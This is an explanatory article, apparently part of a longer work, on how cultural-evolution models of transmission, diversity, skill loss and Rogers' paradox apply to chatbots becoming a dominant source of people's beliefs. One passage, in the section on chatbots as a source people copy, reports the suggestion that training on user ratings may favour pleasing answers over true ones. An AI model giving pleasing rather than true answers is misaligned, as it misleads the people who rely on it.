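# How Beliefs Are Passed On When AI Becomes a Dominant Teacher

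## How beliefs spread, and how AI became a teacher

Cultural evolution is the study of how beliefs, skills and customs change in a population through variation, transmission and selection. It starts from the observation that people get most of their beliefs from other people, such as parents, friends, teachers, writers and broadcasters. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have also been getting answers from chatbots, programs that reply to questions in ordinary language. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. One chatbot can answer hundreds of millions of people in a week, which no human teacher has ever done. Long before chatbots existed, researchers in cultural evolution had models of populations in which everybody learns from one source, and those models are a reasonable starting point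 for studying how AI affects a society's beliefs.

Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024), in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*, date the mathematical study of cultural evolution to 1973, when two Stanford geneticists, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, published the first models of traits passed on by learning as well as by genes. They were reacting to public claims that genes determine intelligence, when children may instead resemble their parents because they learned from them. From 1978 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson added psychology, including the rules learners use to choose whom to copy.

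### One belief, three processes

Many cooks wrongly believe that searing meat over high heat seals in its juices. The crust tastes good, but it lets water through.

Variation means that different people hold different versions of a belief. In one town, some cooks think that searing seals the meat, some think that it only browns it, and some have never wondered. Transmission means that one person passes a version to another, as when a daughter watches her father cook and hears his explanation. Copying is imperfect, so she may remember to sear the meat but forget why. Selection means that people adopt some versions more readily than others. "It seals in the juices" is short and sounds like an explanation, and the steak tastes good whether or not the claim is true, so eating it gives no one a reason to doubt the claim. A belief can therefore spread through selection without being true. Chance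 also affects which versions survive, which researchers call drift. If the only cook in a hamlet who knows that searing doesn't seal the meat moves away, the hamlet loses the correct version.

Individual learning means finding something out from the world oneself. For example, a cook who doubts that searing keeps the juices in a steak could weigh two steaks, sear one, cook both and weigh them again, which would take an evening and two steaks. Social learning means getting a belief or skill from someone or something else, including an AI system, and it usually takes much less time and effort. This difference helps explain Rogers' paradox, the result that easy copying can spread until a population is no better off than if nobody copied.

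### Who learns from whom

In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman classified social learning by the relation between teacher and learner. Cavalli-Sforza later refined the scheme with the anthropologist Barry Hewlett. *Distribution and Transmission of Medicinal Plant Knowledge in the Andean Highlands* (Mathez-Stiefel and Vandebroek, 2011) summarises the four routes of transmission and the consequences the scheme assigns to each. The kitchen examples here are not from that paper.

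| Route | Example | Speed of change | Variation within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child (vertical) | A father shows his daughter how to sear | Slow | High |
| Peer to peer (horizontal) | One flatmate shows another | Can be fast | Can be high |
| One-to-many | A television cook explains it to a million viewers | Fastest | Low |
| Many-to-one | A whole family tells the new son-in-law how it is done | Very slow | Very low |

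Researchers also speak of oblique transmission, in which a young person learns from an adult other than a parent.

Children learn through a mix of these routes. *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers* (Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues, 2024), a review of field studies, found that parents matter most until a child is about four. Other children then become the most frequent teachers, until adolescents turn to adults other than their parents, some of them relatives, for hard skills such as spear hunting. The findings also depend on the question asked. Of 50 adult Chabu men in Ethiopia, 80% mentioned their father when asked how they had learned to hunt with a spear. Of 28 Chabu adolescents asked with whom they preferred to go hunting, 14% mentioned their father. Surveys of what people have learned from chatbots will have the same problem.

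Some beliefs also seem to pass mainly within the family. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* describes a survey in which Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues compared biology undergraduates with their parents and friends. Students resembled their parents most closely in religion, with a correlation of 0.57 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and less closely in politics, at 0.32. These correlations cannot separate the effect of teaching from that of shared genes or a shared neighbourhood. Still, children encounter their family's religion well before they first ask an AI a question, so learning from AI can account for only part of what a person believes.

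### Choosing whom to copy

A learner with several possible teachers needs some rule for choosing among them. The simplest is to copy someone at random. If 60% of a town holds a belief, about 60% of newcomers who follow this rule will adopt it, so the belief's share stays roughly the same.

Conformist learners adopt the majority belief at a higher rate than its share of the population. Suppose each newcomer asks three people and adopts whatever at least two of them say. A belief held by 60% of people is then adopted by about 65% of newcomers. If those newcomers replace the older generation and teach the next one by the same rule, the share rises to about 72% and keeps rising until nearly everybody agrees. If one town starts above 50% and another below, they end up with opposite beliefs. Henrich and Boyd (1998) linked conformity to such differences between human groups in *The Evolution of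 Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*.

Other rules depend on who the teacher is. Payoff-biased learners copy whoever gets the best results. Prestige-biased learners copy whoever commands respect. *COVID-19 vaccination attitudes and uptake*, a study of how parents and peers shape attitudes to vaccines, treats prestige as a stand-in for skill or success, which are harder to see. The study also includes a preference for copying people like oneself. None of these rules guarantees a true belief. The best cook in town may make good steaks because she uses salt and a thermometer, but people who copy her will also pick up her theory of searing, whether or not it is true. Fogarty and colleagues describe a similar effect in archaeology, where researchers model how pottery designs could spread alongside farming without being useful to the farmers.

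### One teacher, many learners

*Semes and Genes in Africa* (Hewlett, De Silvestri and Guglielmino, 2002) lists teachers, leaders, television and the internet as channels of one-to-many transmission, which it describes as common today and rare in the past. The classic expectation is that this kind of transmission allows fast change, because once the teacher adopts a new idea, every new learner gets it. It should also keep variation within the group low, because everybody has the same source.

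The second part has held up better than the first. Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011), in *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*, imagined a small population in which people die one at a time and newcomers take their places. One member is the teacher, and each newcomer copies the teacher for as long as the teacher lives. Their measure of the long-run rate of change is

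R = N × u × π

where N is the number of people, u is how often each person comes up with an innovation, and π is the chance that an innovation eventually takes over the whole group. If newcomers copy at random and no idea has an advantage, π is 1/N, and so R equals u.

In a group of 25 with one teacher, an innovation by the teacher has a 0.52 probability of taking over, and one by anyone else has a 0.02 probability. These probabilities sum to 0.52 + 24 × 0.02 = 1, the same total as under random copying, because the teacher's gain in influence is offset by everyone else's loss. Change speeds up only if the teacher is more inventive than the rest, and even a teacher who innovates twice as often raises the rate of change by only about half. As expected, a group with one teacher in the model has few distinct traits and is highly uniform.

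*The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission* (Seki and Ihara, 2012) then lets ideas differ in how well they last, meaning how well an idea keeps its holders or how well its holders survive. When innovations tended to last better than the ideas they competed with, an innovation in a group of 25 took over with a probability of 0.225 if people copied one another and 0.057 if they copied a teacher. When innovations tended to last worse, the probabilities were 0.024 and 0.029. In this model, a single teacher weakens selection, so durable ideas from the crowd take over much less often and fragile ones slightly more often.

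These numbers should not be applied directly to AI, because persistence is different from truth, the groups are tiny, and the teacher is a mortal whose successor comes from the group. Aoki and colleagues warn that their values are useful only for comparing one route of transmission with another. The source of the teacher's new ideas does seem to matter for AI too, since anything the rest of the population discovers has little effect until the teacher adopts it.

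If each village has its own teacher, beliefs can be uniform within each village while the villages become more different from one another. If all the villages share one teacher, the differences between them disappear too. Unlike a village schoolmaster, a chatbot can teach people in many villages.

### Diversity, accuracy and error correction

A change in who teaches can affect a society's beliefs in at least three ways, and each needs its own measure.

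Belief diversity is how evenly a population is spread over different answers. One can measure it as the chance that two people, picked at random, give different answers:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of people who give one of the answers. If half a town thinks searing seals meat, 30% think it only browns the meat and 20% think it dries the meat out, then D is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.62. If everybody agrees, D is zero. D depends a good deal on which population is measured. If everyone in one village gives one answer and everyone in another village of equal size gives a different one, D is zero in each village but 0.5 for the two combined.

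Accuracy is how close beliefs come to the truth. One can measure it as the share of people who give the right answer to a question or, for a quantity, as the average distance from the true value. Both measures need a truth that somebody can establish independently, which is easy for the weight of a steak and much harder for a disputed policy. Accuracy and diversity can move separately, since a town has no diversity whether everyone gives the right answer or everyone gives the same wrong one.

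In error correction, someone notices that a belief is false, its source replaces it, and the people who learned it replace it too. The natural measures are how long each stage takes and what share of people still hold the false belief a fixed time after the source has dropped it. The stages can run at very different speeds. A television cook who learns the truth about searing can correct herself in the next episode, while viewers who missed it go on teaching the old version to their children.

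### Chatbots as a source people copy

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct attempt to fit AI into this framework. It argues that intelligent machines now affect variation, transmission and selection. It claims that chatbots affect transmission because they have become "cultural models". In this field a model is a person whom others copy, so the claim is that people learn from a chatbot much as they would from a knowledgeable neighbour.

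They argue that earlier tools such as writing kept information but could not explain it. A language model stores a large part of what people have written, as a library does, and can also converse, adapt and instruct, as a teacher does. They think this combination could preserve knowledge that would otherwise fade, and they point to attempts to revive dying languages. It could also pass on faults in its training text, such as the assumption that nurses are women and doctors are men. Communities whose languages have left little text for training may lose something when a chatbot edits their writing. A chatbot combines two of the routes above, because it has learned from a vast number of writers and teaches a vast number of readers.

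Selection happens when companies train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that this may favour pleasing answers over true ones, and that highly believable myths could spread as a result. They are more hopeful about variation. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, found moves that people had not, and professional play improved sharply afterwards.

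They leave the long-run effect on diversity open. Market power and regulation might lead to a few large models and a narrower culture. Personalised models might instead confirm each user's outlook until people no longer share a picture of the world, an outcome they compare to the Tower of Babel.

*Machine culture* is a conceptual paper, and its authors call their list of possible effects "tentative conjectures". Their evidence that people were already learning from chatbots was early and rather mixed: students asking for help with homework, office workers asking for summaries, and programmers asking for code. Some of these uses involve learning, but others are only delegation, as when a student hands in a chatbot's essay without reading it and so acquires no belief from it. The authors consider it an unsolved problem to measure how much of a culture's change comes from machines.

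### How far from a dominant teacher

Use has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI announced more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. At the end of July, it reported more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people worldwide, and more than 100 million of those users were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg.

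How often people use ChatGPT to look things up is a better guide to its role as a teacher. In November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI, put ChatGPT's search-like queries at roughly one-fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). By comparison, Microsoft's chief executive testified in 2023 that Bing had about 3% of the search market after more than a decade of effort, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%*). Fry's figure deserves some caution because 凤凰网 notes that he gave no source for the Google number, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison.

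At face value, ChatGPT receives about one in six of the queries sent to either it or Google. That share both understates and overstates how much ChatGPT teaches. 凤凰网 reports that Fry counted only questions that set off a web search. He left out requests to define a term or explain a simple procedure, which are among the clearest cases of teaching. But many of the searches he did count concern products or finance, and the answers may matter only briefly. People also encounter AI in Google's five-sixths, because Google now shows its own AI-written overviews among its results.

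In the models, a dominant teacher is the one source that every newcomer copies. A looser and more useful standard would be that one system, or a few systems that give the same answers, teaches more than half of the people who learn the answer to a given question. ChatGPT is some way off that standard. Its search volume would have to grow about fivefold relative to Google's to match it, and its weekly users would have to more than triple to include half of humanity. A full assessment would require every provider's share of learners, which could be used to calculate the effective number of teachers (one divided by the sum of the squared shares). One company's user counts are not enough to determine those shares, especially when the same person may consult several chatbots and a parent.

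A worldwide average can also hide dominance on a smaller scale. If a country's schools gave every pupil the same assistant, the pupils would have little choice about whom to copy. For the topics they studied with it, the country would come close to the one-teacher model, whatever the global share.

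## The view that AI narrows what people believe

Several researchers who model culture expect AI to reduce the variety of people's beliefs, and knowledge and skills to improve more slowly as a result. Some of the models behind this view were developed in 2004 and 2007 to explain lost technologies and scientific mistakes. Their results apply to AI only to the extent that their assumptions do.

### Counting teachers

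Most real cases lie somewhere between a single teacher and a crowd of them, and the effective number of teachers shows where. Suppose people learn the answer to some question from four sources. One chatbot teaches 60% of them, a second chatbot 20%, and a textbook and a television programme 10% each. The chance that two learners, picked at random, had the same source is

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42

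With n equally popular sources, the chance would be 1/n, so the four sources are equivalent to 1/0.42, or about 2.4, equally popular ones.

This number determines how fast diversity falls in a simple model. Each source picks a random member of the population, adopts that person's answer and teaches it to all its learners. Two learners with the same source then agree. Two learners with different sources disagree as often as any two people did before. So in each round of learning

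new D = (1 − 0.42) × old D = 0.58 × old D

In the town that disagreed about searing, D would fall from 0.62 to about 0.36 in one round. If the sources kept picking their next answers from the people they had just taught, about 7% of the original diversity would be left after five rounds. With 1,000 equally popular teachers, 99.5% would be left. These are averages, and a single town could lose its variety sooner or later. *Model 9*, part of a tutorial on cultural evolution by Alex Mesoudi, likewise shows that small populations are more likely than large ones to lose traits purely by chance. Here the rate of loss depends on the number of teachers, so a billion people with 2.4 effective teachers would lose variety as fast as a small town with the same number.

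Most of this loss comes from the assumption that each source has a single answer. A chatbot might instead give answers in proportion to how many people hold them, telling only half its users that searing seals the meat if half the town thinks so. Two users of that chatbot would disagree as often as two random people, and a large population would lose almost no diversity. If all four sources gave a stock answer nine times out of ten and a fresh random one otherwise, 13% of the diversity would be left after five rounds, compared with 57% if they gave the stock answer half the time. How much a chatbot's answers vary between users can therefore matter as much as its market share.

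Different chatbots may also give the same answer. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites several studies in which the outputs of different model families increasingly resemble one another. If the two chatbots in the example always agreed, they would count as one source teaching 80% of the learners, and the effective number of teachers would drop from 2.4 to 1.5.

The calculation makes two further assumptions. The first is that the sources keep relearning from people they have taught. If they stuck to their first answers, diversity would drop once and then stay level. The second is that nobody learns independently. If one learner in twenty came up with a new answer in every round, D would settle at about 0.2 instead of heading for zero. With the same rate of new answers but 1,000 equal teachers, it would settle at about 0.99. So the calculation shows a pressure towards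 sameness, but the size of its effect depends on how many people still find things out for themselves.

### When the narrow answer is the cheap one

The count of teachers takes each person's choice of source as given. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, tries to explain why people would choose a narrow source even when a broader one is available. He defines knowledge collapse as the progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and what they think is available and worth having. The second part matters because an archive is of no use if nobody thinks it is worth visiting. He points out that the worry is old. In the twelfth century, the Chinese scholar Yeh Meng-te complained that books had led people to stop memorising and collating texts, so that scholarship declined and errors were repeated.

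Peterson represents everything there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. He calls this a metaphor. In each round, 25 people each decide whether to learn something and how. They can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, which stands for reading a book or going to an archive, or pay less for a draw from an AI. The AI offers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which leaves out more than two-fifths of the curve.

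In the model, public knowledge is the curve estimated from the 100 most recent draws. A person's reward depends on how far her draw moves public knowledge towards the true curve, much as a patent rewards an inventor for something new. However, every draw goes into public knowledge, including those that move it away from the true curve. Someone who settles for the cheap draw to save money therefore thins out the tails of the public curve for everybody.

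Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, where the two curves coincide, to 1, where they don't overlap at all. When AI answers cost as much as full ones, the gap at the end of the simulation was 0.09. When they were 20% cheaper it was 0.22, and when they were half price it was 0.40. (The paper describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but it is about 4.4 times.)

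People in the model can counteract this narrowing. As fewer of them supply rare knowledge, each piece of it moves public knowledge further and earns a larger reward, which gives anyone who notices a reason to pay the full price. The outcome depends on how quickly people revise their estimates of what each kind of draw is worth. In the simulations, quick revision made up for a fairly large discount, and slow revision did little harm when the discount was small. The harm also nearly disappeared when the AI left out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the middle, about a twentieth of the curve.

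The word "collapse" depends on one more assumption, that every ten rounds a new generation takes the public knowledge it inherits to be the full range of what anyone could know. It then searches only within that range, and the AI's limits shrink along with it. When Peterson removed this assumption, the tails beyond the AI's limits thinned out, but the loss didn't get worse over time. Changing the number of rounds between generations made little difference. He suggests that the generations need not be human. For example, people might edit an encyclopedia with AI, one AI might write an article from it, and another might summarize that article for a reader, with each layer dropping a little more. This resembles model collapse, in which AI models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare content first and quality later.

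The assumed difference in effort between asking an AI and using other sources seems realistic, and if anything too small, because asking a chatbot takes seconds and reading a book takes days. Peterson's assumption that AI never makes rare knowledge easier to reach is harder to defend. His own appendix allows that digitising an archive can bring obscure sources to a wider audience, and a chatbot that could find a forgotten paper in that archive would do the same. So the model supports the claim that people will tend to neglect rare ideas if AI makes common ones much easier to reach and leaves rare ones as hard to reach as before. Peterson's remedy is modest and does not involve a ban. For every hundred people who read a one-paragraph summary of a book, he would like somebody to read the book and report what the summary distorted.

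### Why a society can lose skills

Peterson's model assumes a fixed body of knowledge. But people also build new skills on old ones, and the main model of how they do this came from a puzzle about Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. The Tasmanians' ancestors had also had a larger toolkit. At one site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 seven thousand years ago to 15 to 1 three thousand years later, and then bone tools disappeared from the record.

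Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explains the loss with a model in which everybody tries to copy the most skilled person around. Two quantities describe how well they do it. The learning error, α, is how far the typical copier falls short of the person copied. The spread, β, is how much copiers differ from one another. Most end up worse than their teacher. Occasionally, through luck or experiment, somebody ends up better, and the next generation copies that person instead. The average skill then changes in each generation by

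Δz = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. Learning error pulls the average down. Spread raises it, because the best of many varied attempts beats the best of many similar ones, and a larger population makes more attempts.

If a skill has an error of 8 and a spread of 1, the average skill level rises by 0.87 per generation with 4,000 learners and falls by 0.52 with 1,000. The break-even point is about 1,700. A skill that is easier to copy has a smaller error and so a lower break-even point. Henrich uses this to explain why the Tasmanians' stone tools improved slightly while their bone tools vanished. However, he discusses an archaeologist's doubts that the Tasmanians had ever fished, and other researchers deny that population size explains past changes in technology at all.

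The equation implies that a society benefits when learners make different mistakes. An AI tool that helps everyone copy more accurately, but also makes their results more alike, therefore raises average skill in one way and lowers it in another.

### Asking for advice or asking for the essay

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) adds such a tool to Henrich's model. Complement users ask an AI for suggestions and then do the work themselves, and substitute users have the AI do most of it. Both groups learn with less error and less spread than people without AI, and the reductions are larger for substitute users. In the paper's main example, complement use cuts the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitution cuts both by half.

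The table uses Henrich's equation to apply those percentages to a population of 1,000 learners, with an illustrative error of 7 and spread of 1 before anyone uses AI.

| Use of AI | Learning error | Spread | Average learner's distance below the best teacher | Improvement per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 1.00 | 6.4 | 0.48 |
| Complement | 5.6 | 0.95 | 5.1 | 1.51 |
| Substitute | 3.5 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 0.24 |

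People who use AI as a substitute get closest to the best teacher, but their society improves half as fast as one without AI. A society that uses AI as a complement improves fastest, so the model is not an argument against AI in itself. With these values, light use speeds up cultural improvement when it removes a good deal of error but little variety.

Zhong and colleagues ran their own simulation 100 times for each kind of use, starting with 10% of the population as early adopters. Populations with substitute users had higher typical skill at first, but populations with complement users overtook them after 18 generations. A generation is one round of learning, which could be much shorter than a human lifetime. The loss from substitution was larger in larger populations, which fits the equation, where spread is multiplied by a term that grows with N.

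People in the model don't choose complement use, even if it is better in the long run, because they copy the AI habits of whoever has more skill at the moment. Everyone learns from the same best person, and someone who uses AI as a substitute gets closer to that person's level than someone who uses it as a complement. A generation later, the best person to learn from is less skilled than they would otherwise have been, which harms everyone, including those who did their own work. In the simulations, both kinds of AI use displaced learning without AI, and substitution then displaced complement use. Changing the parameters altered how fast this happened but not the outcome.

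Strong boundaries between groups can reverse the result. The researchers divided 1,000 people into three groups: one without AI, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. When 85% of the contacts through which people picked up AI habits were reserved for their own group, complement use eventually spread to all three. The group with more variety had time to pull ahead before substitute use could spread to it, and the others then imitated it. When people mixed freely, substitute use took over in every group. Each outcome comes from a single run. In a broader set of runs with different values for the two kinds of use, complement use won only when more than 90% of these contacts were reserved for people's own group.

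Few modern groups are that closed. An office worker can see how colleagues, friends and strangers online use chatbots, and can copy any of them. Group selection is therefore a weak safeguard unless somebody deliberately maintains the boundaries between groups, as the paper recommends for organisations. It also recommends training several specialised models on different data. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) similarly argues for communities of different AI models, because where one model gets stuck on a problem, another may not. Using several models would increase the effective number of teachers, provided the models gave different answers.

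It is unclear how much weight the simulations deserve. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cite Henrich's model more often than they test it, and that no experiment has yet measured how AI affects error and spread over many generations. They also raise the possibility that people who learn with AI will get through the rounds faster, so that culture reaches a very high level before it stalls. Perhaps the most important omission is that AI in the model only helps people copy the best human and never discovers anything itself. AlphaGo went beyond copying humans, and the paper accepts that AI could speed up progress on problems like Go, which have a well-defined goal. Its warning concerns open-ended work such as art and invention, where nobody knows in advance what the best result would look like.

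### When researchers learn too much from one another

The models so far concern people who copy answers. In other models, people gather evidence and share it, and a community can also agree too soon. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a 2007 paper by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, gives an example with four medical researchers. They have an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that might be better or worse. Their initial probabilities that the new one is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each researcher uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

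Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. If all four researchers see both results and update correctly, their probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. None of them now thinks it is better, so nobody tries it again and no further evidence about it comes in. When the new treatment is better, this happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56, so she would have run another trial and might have found that the new treatment is better.

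Zollman then simulated larger groups of researchers who shared results in three patterns. In the first, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. In the second, they also saw the results of one central member. In the third, everyone saw everyone's results. The plain ring settled on the better treatment most often and the fully connected group least often, though the fully connected group was by far the fastest. The greater reliability of sparse networks became known as the Zollman effect.

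Zollman's other results suggest caution about applying this result to AI just because the central member looks like a dominant teacher. Among all the possible networks of six people, the best predictor of failure was the share of possible connections that existed, and how unequally people were connected didn't matter. The danger comes from everybody reacting to the same few results at once. A chatbot that told every researcher in a field about each new finding would create that danger, even if it reported the findings perfectly.

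Researchers dispute how often the effect occurs. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports simulations of the same model with a much wider range of settings. Zollman had compared a treatment that works 50% of the time with one that works 50.1% of the time, a difference that is extremely hard to detect. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also benefited less from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The ring found it 100% of the time but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

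So in these models limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the options are nearly equal, the group is small, or each round brings little data. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies. A few stubborn or adventurous researchers could keep testing the unpopular option, or the field could demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. Either would preserve disagreement for a while without withholding evidence from anyone. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite work in which well-connected groups do better when some members are biased and try to sway the others.

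*Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) finds that denser networks can help or harm even ideal reasoners. Sparse networks make people more responsive to their own evidence, which gives others something to learn from, while dense networks make it easier for strong evidence to overturn a mistaken consensus. A chatbot with a very large audience might also make such corrections easier, which is a point against the narrowing view.

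Experiments with people have produced conflicting results. Rosenstock and colleagues mention one from 2008 in which less connected groups seemed to do better at difficult searches. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites another, by Mason and Watts, in which groups with shorter chains of contact between members scored higher. The 2026 paper also reports a similar test with AI agents in place of people, which found no clear effect. There is some evidence from real science as well. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018) traced which articles about the same claim shared authors, methods and references, and found that centralised communities were more likely to produce results that could not be replicated. The pattern fits Zollman's worry about shared errors, but centralised fields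 may also differ from others in what they study.

### What if the lost beliefs were false?

One objection is that many of the beliefs a society loses are false, and it is better off without them. If every cook learned from a chatbot that searing doesn't seal in the juices, cooks would all agree on that question and know more than before. Peter and colleagues worry about narrowing but concede that sameness "is not an issue in and of itself". Training that makes an AI model more accurate usually reduces the range of things it is likely to write.

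The objection is particularly awkward for Peterson because he defines the truth as the whole curve, rare ideas included. In his model, losing a rare idea always moves the public further from the truth, even if the idea is a crank's. He seems to have in mind questions without one verifiable answer. If someone asks what causes inflation and an AI replies "monetary policy", he says the problem is that the answer leaves out the other schools of economic thought, not that it is made up.

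A better reply is that narrowing doesn't necessarily remove false beliefs. In the earlier example, four sources each pick an answer at random. If 20% of the population starts with the right answer, that share stays at 20% on average, so expected accuracy doesn't change. But diversity keeps falling until everybody agrees, with a 20% chance that everybody is right and an 80% chance that everybody is wrong. If everybody is wrong, no one is left who could correct the others. A good teacher does much better than a random pick, though. Where an AI can already tell the right answer from the wrong ones, it can make people both more accurate and more alike, and the objection succeeds.

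Narrowing what people believe can remove good ideas before anyone can tell they are good. In Henrich's model, nearly all departures from the best available practice make things worse, but all improvement comes from the few that don't. No one can identify those few beforehand, so a society has to tolerate the failures to get them. Henrich calls variation "the fuel for the engines of any selective evolutionary process". Zollman's four researchers similarly gave up a true belief that looked false on the evidence they had.

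This reply doesn't justify keeping every false belief forever. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that diversity helps a group if it dissolves once the group reaches consensus, but does harm if it is imposed persistently. Rosenstock and colleagues found that temporary disagreement was valuable in all the models they discuss, but poor communication was not. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) recommends that groups protect the stage at which people come up with solutions independently, for example by only partly connecting their subgroups. The harm in these models comes from agreeing too early, so evidence that AI makes beliefs more alike supports the narrowing view only if some of that convergence is on questions that are still open.

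## The view that people stop finding things out

The narrowing models mostly assume that some people will keep finding things out for themselves. Other researchers ask whether those people will continue once an AI can answer in seconds. The AI learned its answers from people who found things out, so if they stop, it has less to learn from, and what it has already learned goes out of date. This worry is more about accuracy than variety, because if nobody investigates, nobody can notice when the answers are no longer true.

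### Rogers' paradox

The argument long predates chatbots. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined an animal, the snerdwump, whose surroundings occasionally change, and with them the best way to behave. Some snerdwumps learn individually, at some loss of fitness, and always discover the best behaviour. Others copy a random member of the previous generation.

Individual learners do equally well whatever everyone else does, but how well copiers do depends on the people they copy. When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has just investigated, so they get recent information without having to investigate themselves. When everybody copies, nobody is investigating, and the copied behaviour may be many generations old. At some proportion of copiers in between, the two methods work equally well. Natural selection pushes snerdwumps toward that proportion, and people would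 reach it by switching to whichever method seems to work better.

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 and an outdated one nothing, that finding out costs 0.3 and copying is free, and that the right answer has a 5% chance of changing in each generation. Rogers' formula then gives these payoffs:

| Share who find out for themselves | Their payoff | Copiers' payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
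| 90% | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 12.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

People keep switching to copying as long as copiers do better than investigators. The average is highest, at about 0.81, when a little under 40% of people find out for themselves, but the switching continues until only 12.3% do. Everybody then gets 0.70, the same as if copying had been impossible. This is Rogers' paradox. Each person who switches to copying saves the 0.3 but leaves everyone else with slightly older information to copy.

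Rogers concluded that the model must lack something important, since human culture has plainly helped people to live almost anywhere. He suggested that real people might copy whoever is successful, learn useful behaviour more readily than useless behaviour, improve on what they copy, or choose how to learn according to the information they have.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a strategy in *Critical social learning* that became one of the standard answers. A critical social learner copies an answer, checks it, and looks for her own if it fails. In their model, this always does better than pure copying and usually better than pure individual learning. It can lose its advantage over individual learning when copying is very inaccurate, when the world changes very quickly, or when copying takes much more effort than learning individually.

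### An AI that learns from its users

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI to Rogers' model. It simulates 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. Someone who tries to discover the best behaviour succeeds about 63% of the time, after the model's penalty for trying is included. People who behave in the best way are somewhat more likely to survive each step, and newcomers adopt the survivors' learning habits. Asking the AI carries no penalty, and at each step the AI becomes exactly as accurate as the average person.

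The share of people who behaved in the best way settled at 58% both without any copying and with the AI. It stayed the same even when copying other people was harder or less reliable than copying the AI. An AI of this kind can spread what people know but not add to it, so Rogers' reasoning still applies.

The researchers then tested two ways users could be more careful. In one, people could not ask the AI when they were likely to do better by finding out for themselves. They relied on it much less, but the population ended up knowing no more than before. In the other, a strategy called critical social learning, people saw the AI's answer and could override it by finding out for themselves. This raised the population's knowledge, though by less when the world changed very rapidly.

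Their formula shows why overriding the AI works. A user fails only if the AI is wrong and her own attempt fails too. If the AI is right 58% of the time and she succeeds 63% of the time, she fails in about 16% of cases (0.42 × 0.37) and is right in the other 84%. The AI then learns from better-informed people and improves as well. However, the formula assumes that she always recognises a wrong answer, and does so without effort. A cook who gets a wrong answer about searing but still eats a good steak has no sign that the answer was wrong.

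Collins and colleagues also modelled AI use eroding people's own abilities, so that each time someone learned from the AI, their chance of success at individual learning fell by a tenth. If the AI was the only source to copy, the population ended up knowing less than it would have with critical social learning and no such erosion. If people could also copy one another, though with more effort, they gradually moved away from the AI and their knowledge stayed high. In a further version, the AI could investigate the world for itself. When it did so reliably and with little effort, the population's knowledge rose substantially even if nobody checked the answers. When it investigated with little effort but badly, people became worse informed unless they were already overriding it.

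### Copies that fade and copies that go out of date

Those simulations leave out model collapse, because nobody in them trains an AI on the output of an earlier AI. Researchers still disagree about how to define model collapse and how realistic the usual experiments on it are.

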